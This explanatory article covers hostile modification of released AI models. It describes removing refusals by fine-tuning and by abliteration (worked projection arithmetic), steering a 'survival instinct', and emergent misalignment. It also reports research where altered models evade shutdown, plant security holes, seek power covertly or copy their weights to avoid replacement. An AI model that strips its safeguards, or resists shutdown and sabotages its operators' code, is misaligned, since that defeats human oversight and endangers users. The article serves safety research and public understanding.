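# Hostile modification of released AI models

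## What released models are and how they can be altered

Hostile modification of an AI model means changing the model, or the instructions and programs around it, to produce behaviour its developer trained against or its users would reject. It mainly concerns released models, also called open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying numbers so that anyone can download, run and change them. Meta's Llama series and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are well-known examples, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's machines, and the public can use it only through the provider's service.

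People routinely modify released models, mostly for ordinary reasons. Hostile modifications range from removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests to giving it a goal that it pursues against the people running it. The claim that the second is possible is much stronger and needs its own evidence, because of what a model consists of and where its behavior comes from.

### Weights and training

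A language model takes in text and computes what text should follow. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. The glossary of the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) compares weights to dials that training adjusts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's units, and explains that when the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm strengthens some connections and weakens others to improve the next attempt. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can yet learn what the model will do by reading through them.

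Developers set the weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned facts, languages and programming, but it only continues text. If given a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

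The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own and reward the ones people prefer. This stage gives the model its courteous tone and trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a cyberattack.

A model gets its knowledge from an expensive early stage of training and its refusals from a much cheaper later one, although both are stored in the same weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas researchers have taught already strong models new skills with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a better model's output. An attacker who starts from published weights gets the expensive stage free and only has to disrupt the behavior trained last.

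### Why nobody can recall or watch a published copy

The provider of a hosted model can screen requests and replies, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and replace the model overnight if it is faulty. A provider that publishes the weights gives up these controls. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it.

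Websites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users. Removal does not affect copies already on private disks or other sites. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses do little to stop someone who intends to break them. A copy that runs on its owner's hardware sends no record of its use to the developer, and the UK government judged that such private use would probably go undetected.

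The same freedom makes released models useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records there, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model to their language when no company would do it for them. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attempted exploit.

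Keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model either. Someone could steal them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Others can also train a new model on a hosted model's replies. Researchers did this with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to create Alpaca, a released model that lacked GPT-3.5's safety features.

### Six places to make a change

In the hypothetical example used throughout, a developer releases a coding assistant, and a software firm downloads it and runs it on its own servers. The assistant reads the firm's code, edits files and runs tests. Anyone who controls a copy can alter it at six points.

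The most familiar way to alter a released model is to change its weights through further training. This is called fine-tuning, and it trains the finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. A firm might use it to teach its assistant the firm's house style. An attacker runs the same procedure with different examples, and nothing in the procedure itself marks it as hostile.

Someone can also edit the weights directly, since they are numbers in a file that arithmetic can change without new training. The best-known way to do this is called "abliteration" by its users (from "ablation", the surgical removal of a part, and "obliteration"). It involves finding a pattern inside the network that goes with refusing and removing the weights' contribution to it.

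A third way to alter a model is to change its internal activity while it runs. Between reading a request and producing a reply, the model computes many intermediate numbers. A person with access to the running program can add to these numbers or cancel some of them at every step, which changes the replies without changing the developer's published file on disk.

An attacker can also rewrite the standing instructions, the text that the operator places before every conversation. The firm's instructions might describe the assistant's job and put the customer database off limits. Rewriting them takes no training and hardly any skill. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought it likely that, if released models became capable enough, any hacker would write such instructions for them, for purposes ranging from petty fraud to mass killing. CBS News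 reported that Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, got the released model Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous material by interfering with its standing instructions.

The fifth point is the program around the model. A chat service usually wraps its model in filters that block some inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs a private copy can leave them out. The surrounding program can also add abilities, in which case engineers call it a scaffold. An early scaffold, AutoGPT, left the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 unchanged but prompted the model to split a large task into smaller ones, hand these to further copies of itself, store notes and browse the web.

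Finally, many people use released models through a company that runs them, and an intruder at that company can swap one copy for another. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model with a publicly available abliterated copy, which answered customers' requests for just over two days. When Prime Intellect tested the substitute, it scored the same as the original on two capability benchmarks but refused only 1 of a set of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 98 for the original. If the company's account of its own breach is right, a customer who sent only ordinary work had little chance of noticing.

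Comparing a suspect model file with the developer's original will reveal fine-tuning, direct editing and most substitutions. The comparison will miss changes an operator makes to the model's internal activity, instructions or scaffold, because those changes leave the file intact.

### Three different results

An attacker who alters the coding assistant by one of these routes could produce any of three results, which people often confuse when discussing the subject.

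The altered model may now obey anyone, including a thief, as readily as it obeys the firm. It writes a password-stealing program that the original declines to write. Otherwise it behaves like the assistant the firm knew, fixing bugs and stopping when asked.

A modified model may disobey its rightful operator. For example, it may rewrite the payments code after a programmer tells it to leave that code alone, or finish a job after the programmer orders it to stop partway through. The model does not need a further purpose to behave this way, and it may still refuse to write a program that steals passwords.

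The model may also pursue a harmful or self-preserving aim. For example, it may leave a small security hole each time it repairs something, or it may come across a message about the firm's plan to replace it next week and copy its weights to a machine outside the firm. Nobody at the firm asked for either behaviour, and the behaviour appears across unrelated jobs.

Evidence for one of these results is weak evidence for the others. An assistant that leaves security holes might still refuse everything the original refused, so a test made of harmful requests would not reveal the change. Similarly, a demonstration that refusals can be removed easily does not show how easily someone could install an aim, or how well the aim would persist in situations the model's training had not covered. The results can also be combined. An attacker who wants the assistant to spread through other people's computers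 will probably have to remove its refusals as well, because the original would decline many of the steps.

A criminal who downloads the assistant and runs it at home counts as its "rightful operator", so a copy that carries out his orders is obedient, however bad the orders are. The term "disobedience" applies when somebody else is entitled to give the orders, such as a firm that unknowingly installed an altered copy, or the owner of a computer to which a copy has spread.

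### Misuse, aims and drives

When a criminal uses an obedient model, the harmful purpose is his. The harm stops if he loses interest, and an investigator can identify his purpose by reading his requests. But if an attacker installs a harmful aim in a copy of the model, the copy can keep leaving security holes in its work for a firm even if the attacker does nothing more. The firm's requests are innocent, so reading them doesn't reveal the aim.

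A model without refusals can look, from outside, like a model with an aim. Mindgard's staff told CBS News that they were most interested in how Kimi 2.6 behaved after the first breach. It took a new name, offered more dangerous material without further prompting, and wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. But the testers had also told it to think up a use for its "newly unrestricted capabilities" and to "abandon all caution", and a model that simply lacked refusals might respond to such a sweeping request in much the same way. The same conduct during an unrelated task, such as fixing a bug, would be better evidence of an aim.

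An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Tool-like AI answers or acts only when asked and pursues nothing between requests. A drive is a tendency to pursue or protect something across situations, beyond the task at hand. Self-preservation here means behaviour that keeps a system running or unaltered against the wishes of those entitled to stop or change it. These definitions describe what a system does and leave open whether it feels anything, as do the definitions that Bengio and colleagues give for deception and similar capabilities.

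Being an agent and having a drive are separate properties. The unaltered coding assistant may take two hundred steps to find and fix a fault, then report the repair and stop, which makes it an agent without a drive. A chat model with no tools could have a drive if it steered every conversation towards persuading people not to replace it.

An operator can put a standing instruction such as "keep yourself running whatever happens" at the start of every conversation, and the model may then resist shutdown in one job after another. The tendency lasts until someone deletes the instruction. Fine-tuning that produced the same behaviour would put it into the weights, so every later copy of the modified model would have it too. Whether a tendency that depends on an instruction counts as a drive is partly a matter of definition. For people trying to shut the model down, it matters more how hard the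 tendency is to find and remove.

### Where the worry was stated

Bengio's essay described how people could make released models deliberately dangerous. Language models of the time had little or no agency, he wrote, but Auto-GPT had shown that people could turn them into goal-driven systems. He argued that once a recipe existed, it would take only one or a few people with murderous intentions to do this.

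The UK government included a version of this in its discussion paper a few months later. According to the paper, an AI system that actively reduces human control would need both a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could arise by accident, from goals its developers never intended, or a bad actor could give the system such an objective, such as "a self-preservation objective". People might do this to inflict harm, to gain attention for a cause, or because they regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor, and they might remove any safeguards that stood in the way.

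The paper is hardly an independent second opinion, since a footnote to its self-preservation example cites Bengio's writings and his testimony to the US Senate, and he sat on the UK government's panel that reviewed it. It reports no case of anyone having done it. It also calls the threat controversial among experts and says the capabilities of 2023 were too weak to pose a significant risk of this kind. That last judgement is now dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a later generation.

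In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed people deliberately directing an AI system to undermine human control as one way that control could be undermined. They added that someone might do this out of attachment to AI systems and a wish to free them from restrictions. They described accidental misalignment as the more common concern, and considered it significantly uncertain how many people hold such motives and whether those people could make a future system act on them.

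## Removing a model's refusals

Removing refusals is easy, and researchers have measured it better than any other hostile modification. Developers add refusals late, with relatively little training, so a little more training can remove them. The knowledge an attacker wants is usually already in the weights.

### How a few examples undo the training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the total loss over the training examples. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer it is supposed to learn. It is close to zero if the model was already likely to give that answer and large if it was unlikely to.

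Suppose someone asks the coding assistant for a password-stealing program, and the assistant assigns a 99% probability to opening with a refusal and 1% to opening with the code. If an attacker trains it to open with the code, the loss starts at about 4.6 and falls to about 0.1 once the probability of that opening reaches 90%. This training mostly changes which reply the assistant gives. It teaches the assistant hardly any programming, because the assistant could already write software that reads files and sends data over a network.

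The attacker doesn't need an example for every forbidden subject either. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. They trained it on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than 20 cents. Then they tried 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the top score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, a released model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%.

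Customers could also do some of this damage by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. They suggested that fine-tuning may partly undo the model's safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. A firm could remove some of its coding assistant's refusals just by fine-tuning it on house style.

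Those models are long out of date, but in February 2025 FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran similar tests on stronger ones. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a released 70-billion-weight model from DeepSeek's R1 series, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. They had so far tried only cleverly worded prompts on the full R1, which is almost ten times larger. An automatic judge decided whether each reply to a harmful request was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing the help was.

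Before the fine-tuning, the four models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused. The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and the models answered even the most frequently refused request seven times.

Restrictions on what customers could use as training data for the hosted models didn't stop the attack. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped at least the fairly crude version of the attack they used. Such a filter would not help with private copies of the DeepSeek model.

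### One direction among thousands

Removing refusals doesn't require further training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 released chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. While a model works on a request, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team averaged the arrows for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result was a direction in which the activity moves when a request is harmful.

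When the researchers erased this direction from a model's activity, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it instead, models refused harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model from Google replied that the information could be dangerous. This second result suggests that the direction plays a large part in refusal. Erasing it might have stopped refusals only by damaging the model, but it is much harder to explain in that way why adding it causes them.

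To erase a direction is to project it out, which takes only a little arithmetic. Imagine a model whose internal activity consists of two numbers. Let the refusal direction be $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, an arrow of length 1, and let the activity during a request for malware be $x = (2, 1)$. To find how much of $x$ lies along $r$, multiply the matching numbers and add the results: $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Then take that much of $r$ away from $x$:

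$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new arrow has no component along $r$, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. The part of $x$ at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. If that part carries the subject of the request and the programming language, the rest of the network still receives them, and only the signal for refusing is gone. The operation removes one dimension out of two in this toy model but only one out of thousands in a real model, which helps explain why so much other information survives.

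Someone who holds the weights can make the equivalent subtraction once, in the file, so that the network can no longer produce activity along $r$. This is the original form of abliteration. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing would cost less than five dollars for a model with 70 billion weights. In one of their comparisons, on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, erasing the direction cut the share of harmful requests that got a standard refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The edited model could still recite a refusal when asked, so the edit hadn't simply blocked the phrases.

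The edit was less effective on Llama 2 when Meta's default standing instructions, which include safety guidelines, remained in place. In a test of the 7-billion-weight version, the attack succeeded on 22.6% of harmful requests with the instructions and 79.9% without them. The instructions give a released model little protection, since anyone who can edit the weights can also delete them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicated the idea of a single direction by calculating a separate one for each of 11 sets of refusals and finding that they pointed different ways. A model represents declining a dangerous request differently from declining one that is too vague to answer. Steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, though, so a single direction is still a rough approximation. According to the review of this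 research in *Minionese* (2026), a model may also go on representing a request as harmful after someone has suppressed its refusal. If so, recognising harm and declining to help are partly separate processes, and an attacker only has to disrupt the second.

Newer models might resist better if their training spreads refusal more widely through the network. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests they still refused after various kinds of editing. With methods that erase directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a different approach, which Young ran only once per model, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. He gave every method the same limited search,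 and a more patient attacker might do better. His results give no reason to expect that refusals will become hard to remove just because models improve.

### From a research result to a download

Until late 2025, people who wanted to abliterate a model needed some understanding of how the network worked. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automated the job. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

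The Financial Times tried the tool in May 2026 and reported removing the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The report also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In tests the Financial Times ran with Alice, an AI security company, altered models answered questions about chemical and biological weapons, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that abliteration was a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own before release.

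Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers are his own. The number of downloads can also exceed the number of users, since one person or automated program can download the same file many times.

Other counts also show rapid growth. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, NPR put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Transformer reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, that over 6,500 models on the site in July were labelled as abliterated, uncensored or made with Weidmann's tool, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Hugging Face forbids models designed for breaking into systems or writing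 malware, and in early October it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was openly advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other altered models from the same developer stayed up, including one that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Some totals are much higher because they cover different things. 10a Labs found 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with removing safeguards by March 2026, but only 3,471 held original altered models. Another 8,164 were copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 "uncensored" models a year earlier, but its earliest entries include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which had never been trained to refuse.

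The compressed copies make takedowns less effective, because a model can remain available long after Hugging Face deletes the original page. Three accounts had made 52% of these copies, mostly from models that other people had altered. In September 2026, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* described a company that lets customers use altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 in a web browser, without downloading anything. Prime Intellect's customers received an abliterated model without asking for one.

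### What the model loses

Removing a model's refusals does little harm to its performance on most standard tests, which makes the removal more serious. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model in each of five families before and after the edit. Scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by at most 1.5 on school-level maths problems. All five models did worse on a test of truthfulness, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) repeated the MMLU comparison on six models, most of them newer, and found a change of at most 2.1 points.

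The damage is greater on harder problems. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers edited four models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, then tested them on competition maths, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, the scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. A model that had solved 60 problems out of 100 would then solve between 42 and 57. The researchers suspect that the refusal direction overlaps with something the models use for general reasoning. A test in which the model answers with just a single letter could easily miss this damage.

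Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers worse. One of the altered DeepSeek models that Murphy and colleagues produced scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, better than the version they chose to report. But when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality had dropped badly. The automatic judge's scores didn't reflect this, so compliance rates from this kind of test probably overstate how much useful help a criminal would get.

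Removing a model's refusals does not give it abilities it lacked. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), abliteration cut refusals to zero or nearly zero in coding models of three sizes, while their code remained sound. But according to Young's summary of work on abliterated coding models, those asked to insert security holes into programs agreed and then succeeded only about as often as their size allowed. In another experiment he cites, editing raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The Financial Times noted that OpenAI had made use of this limit by keeping dangerous material out of its released models' training data.

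An attacker gains very little by removing a weak model's refusals, but he gains more as released models improve. According to 何, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that with its safeguards removed it complied with every harmful request in the test. An attacker who removes those safeguards therefore gets an assistant that can sometimes break into a browser.

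### Why people want a model that never refuses

Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that a very small group of companies decides what they may be used for. He argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power would become permanent.

Security work is the most concrete case. Someone who defends a network may need to write attack code to test it, and ordinary models often refuse. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated a break-in to its own systems and closed models treated the investigation as an attack. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai makes the same argument for the company's service, which SC Media says still lacks robust identity checks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police could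 use altered models to simulate terrorist plots. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice and has little enthusiasm for the technology, accepts that altered models help with catching criminals and with security research.

Some people clearly want uncensored models for harmful purposes. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and there may never be good statistics because the models run on private computers. The closest substitute is 10a Labs' survey of 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots. But criminals have little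 reason to publish their code, and the survey could only cover published code.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, called for research into ways to let people customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards, according to 何.

### A more obedient model

SC Media quotes the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon comparing abliterated models to "sociopaths". Hunter was struck by how cheerful some of them were about helping to build a bomb, and he worried that such a model could encourage a lonely person to go through with it. That danger is real even if the model doesn't want anything. Post-training makes assistants warm and encouraging about nearly every request, and with the refusals gone, the same warmth probably extends to requests the model would once have declined.

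After editing the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, Arditi and colleagues checked it for wider changes. On a random sample of harmless requests, its answers were almost indistinguishable from the original's, and often identical. When asked which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as the unedited model, although the reasons it gave no longer made much sense. These informal checks on one small model, which the team called preliminary, gave no sign that the edit had given the model a purpose. Fine-tuning on harmful answers is less targeted and may well change more than the refusals.

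It would be odd if removing the model's refusals had given it a drive of its own, since a refusal is about as close as the original coding assistant comes to disobeying its user. A model with such a drive might carry on after its user told it to stop. The abliterated copy would presumably stop, though none of these studies tested that. It might try to stay running if its user ordered it to, because it is less likely to refuse orders of any kind, but it would be acting on the user's wish rather than its own.

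## Making a model resist shutdown, disobey or pursue harm

An attacker who wants a model to resist shutdown, or to work against the people who run it, has to add something to the model, whereas removing refusals takes something out. The attacker can train the model further, add to its internal activity while it runs, or give it new instructions. Researchers have tried all three, and each can change a model's answers a great deal. It is much less clear whether any of them gives a model an aim that it would act on, because in most of the experiments researchers only asked the model questions.

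### Hostility from flawed code

Training a model on hostile text easily makes it hostile, but examples that contain no hostility can have the same effect, as Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered by accident in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to someone who was tired of their husband. When the researchers asked for its wish, it answered that it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The team named the effect emergent misalignment, and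 *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

Most of the altered model's answers were still normal, and the rate of misaligned ones depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Unaltered GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect more weakly, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

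The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the request described as teaching material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The second comparison is more informative because the code was nearly the same as the code that did produce it. The difference was that the examples now implied a teacher showing students a flaw, rather than a programmer giving a customer flawed code without saying so.

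Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The altered model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, and models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than it did. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Training on risky financial advice changed its answers to innocent questions, but testing it with a standard set of harmful requests gave no strong sign of a problem.

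Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Each task told the model how its answer would be graded, and the grading method had an obvious flaw. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which reused the tasks, describes one that asked for a thank-you note and scored it by counting phrases like "grateful". Unlike insecure code, a note stuffed with thanks harms nobody, but training on such tricks still led to other kinds of misbehaviour, including attempts to evade shutdown. An attacker's training data therefore need not mention shutdown, and someone who inspected it might see nothing worse than odd thank-you notes.

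### Training for power

An attacker who wanted a model to have a particular aim would more likely train for it directly. In 2025, an independent researcher fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character in an office, after filtering out the openly malicious ones. The researcher then tested the model with prompts from five other settings, including running an online gaming guild and scenarios about oversight and shutdown. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and, separately, for open misalignment.

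The original model scored low on both power-seeking and misalignment, while the fine-tuned one averaged 54 and 46 respectively. The researcher concluded that a model can seek power without showing strong misalignment. The scores hardly support this, because 46 is not low and an eight-point gap on a scale applied by a single automatic judge is weak evidence that the traits are separate. The evidence that the behavior spread beyond the subject of the training examples is more convincing, since examples of office politics changed the model's advice about guilds and budgets.

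A smaller experiment from 2024 shows how readily a model can make up an aim. The post *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs* describes fine-tuning GPT-4 on only 10 to 20 coding examples, up to half of which contained deliberate security holes. In the examples, the model mentioned noticing a "reason" to write good or bad code but never gave the reason. On new tasks, the fine-tuned models supplied their own reasons, such as sabotaging a competitor, taking over the world, avoiding shutdown and, in one case, escaping a "Kolmogorov complexity bomb", a meaningless term. In the worst model, about 48% of the coding answers either combined a security hole with deceptive reasoning or held back for the moment to gain trust.

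The author called this a proof of concept and did not evaluate the non-coding answers in detail. The aims changed from one answer to the next, which makes them look more like fiction than a real purpose. One simple explanation is that the training had taught the models that a hidden reason existed, and a program that continues text will fill in a missing reason with something plausible, or occasionally with nonsense.

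### What the training strengthens

Researchers at OpenAI have suggested why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on other subjects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, which the researchers call personas. If it later trains on insecure code or false medical advice, the easiest way to fit the examples may be to strengthen the persona of someone who would give such answers. The model may then also give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, such as husbands or world government.

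Nadaf tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the model write a reply, then fed that reply back to it twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, overlapped far more than chance would produce, and Nadaf took the overlap as the model's representation of a reckless persona.

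Next he fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this pattern from its activity at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. He then added the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned, and the rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added, to as much as 45.4%. The second result is stronger evidence because removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which left it nothing to generalise from. Adding the pattern produced broad hostility without any fine-tuning, so the basis for that hostility must already have been in the model.

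Nadaf's results come from one model, and they slightly reverse Betley's most telling comparison. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the supposedly harmless teaching version.

### How reliable the effect is

A misalignment rate of a few per cent may show only that fine-tuning has disturbed the model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on examples of harmless preferences. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.9%), and one trained on scatological preferences did so in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). Some studies have reported about the same rates for openly malicious data.

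*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the form of the examples also matters. Rewriting requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. The internal pattern associated with misalignment also differed between models trained on code and models trained on advice. These results count against the idea that any bad example activates the same evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a more regular relationship, in which models usually became more misaligned the better they fitted the narrow examples.

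The widest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight released models on each of 13 sets of examples known to cause the effect. For 12 of the sets they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. Then they tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any that fell within the subject of the training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before the training and $r'$ after it, the score was

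$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This score is the fraction of the distance from the model's starting rate to 100% that it covered during training. A model that gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because it went half of the way from 60% to 100%. A score of zero means no change. These models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before training, so the deception scores can make the increase look larger than it was.

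Ministral 3, a 14-billion-weight model, had an overall average score of 0.565, and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.306. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 0.079, and Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, averaged 0.001. The comparison models stayed close to zero, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley's eight questions, though it did make the models more discriminatory.

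The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers are solving the problem. Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8. They used a common kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by altering only parts of a network, and Qwen3.8's unusual design means that this method leaves much of the network unchanged. An attacker who trained all the weights might change the model more. The researchers also did only one training run for each combination of model and examples.

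Emergent misalignment is therefore an unreliable tool for an attacker, who can't choose what the model becomes hostile about. The best-known method of producing it also barely works on many models. Emergent misalignment matters more because a firm could cause it by accident when fine-tuning on poor data, and because it is evidence that the weights already contain hostile patterns of text that an attacker could strengthen on purpose.

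### Adding a "survival instinct"

When Nadaf added a pattern to the internal activity of an untouched model, he was steering it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had already used steering on answers about survival. They started from multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed what they called survival instinct and the other did not. They ran the model on each question twice, with a different answer letter at the end, and recorded its internal activity at that letter. Averaging the differences over all $n$ questions gave a steering vector $v$:

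$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activity with the survival answer to question $i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the activity with the other answer. Most of what the two share, such as the subject of the question, cancels out. While the model writes a new reply, the method changes its activity from $h$ to $h'$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value subtracts the vector. Unlike abliteration, which removes the activity along a direction, this method pushes the activity along the direction by a chosen amount.

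The team made another vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. A typical question was whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. They tested a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 50 new questions for each trait, and combined the vectors with instructions to show or avoid the trait. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer that showed the trait.

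| Trait and instructions | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct, no instructions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Survival instinct, told to show it | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct, told to avoid it | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
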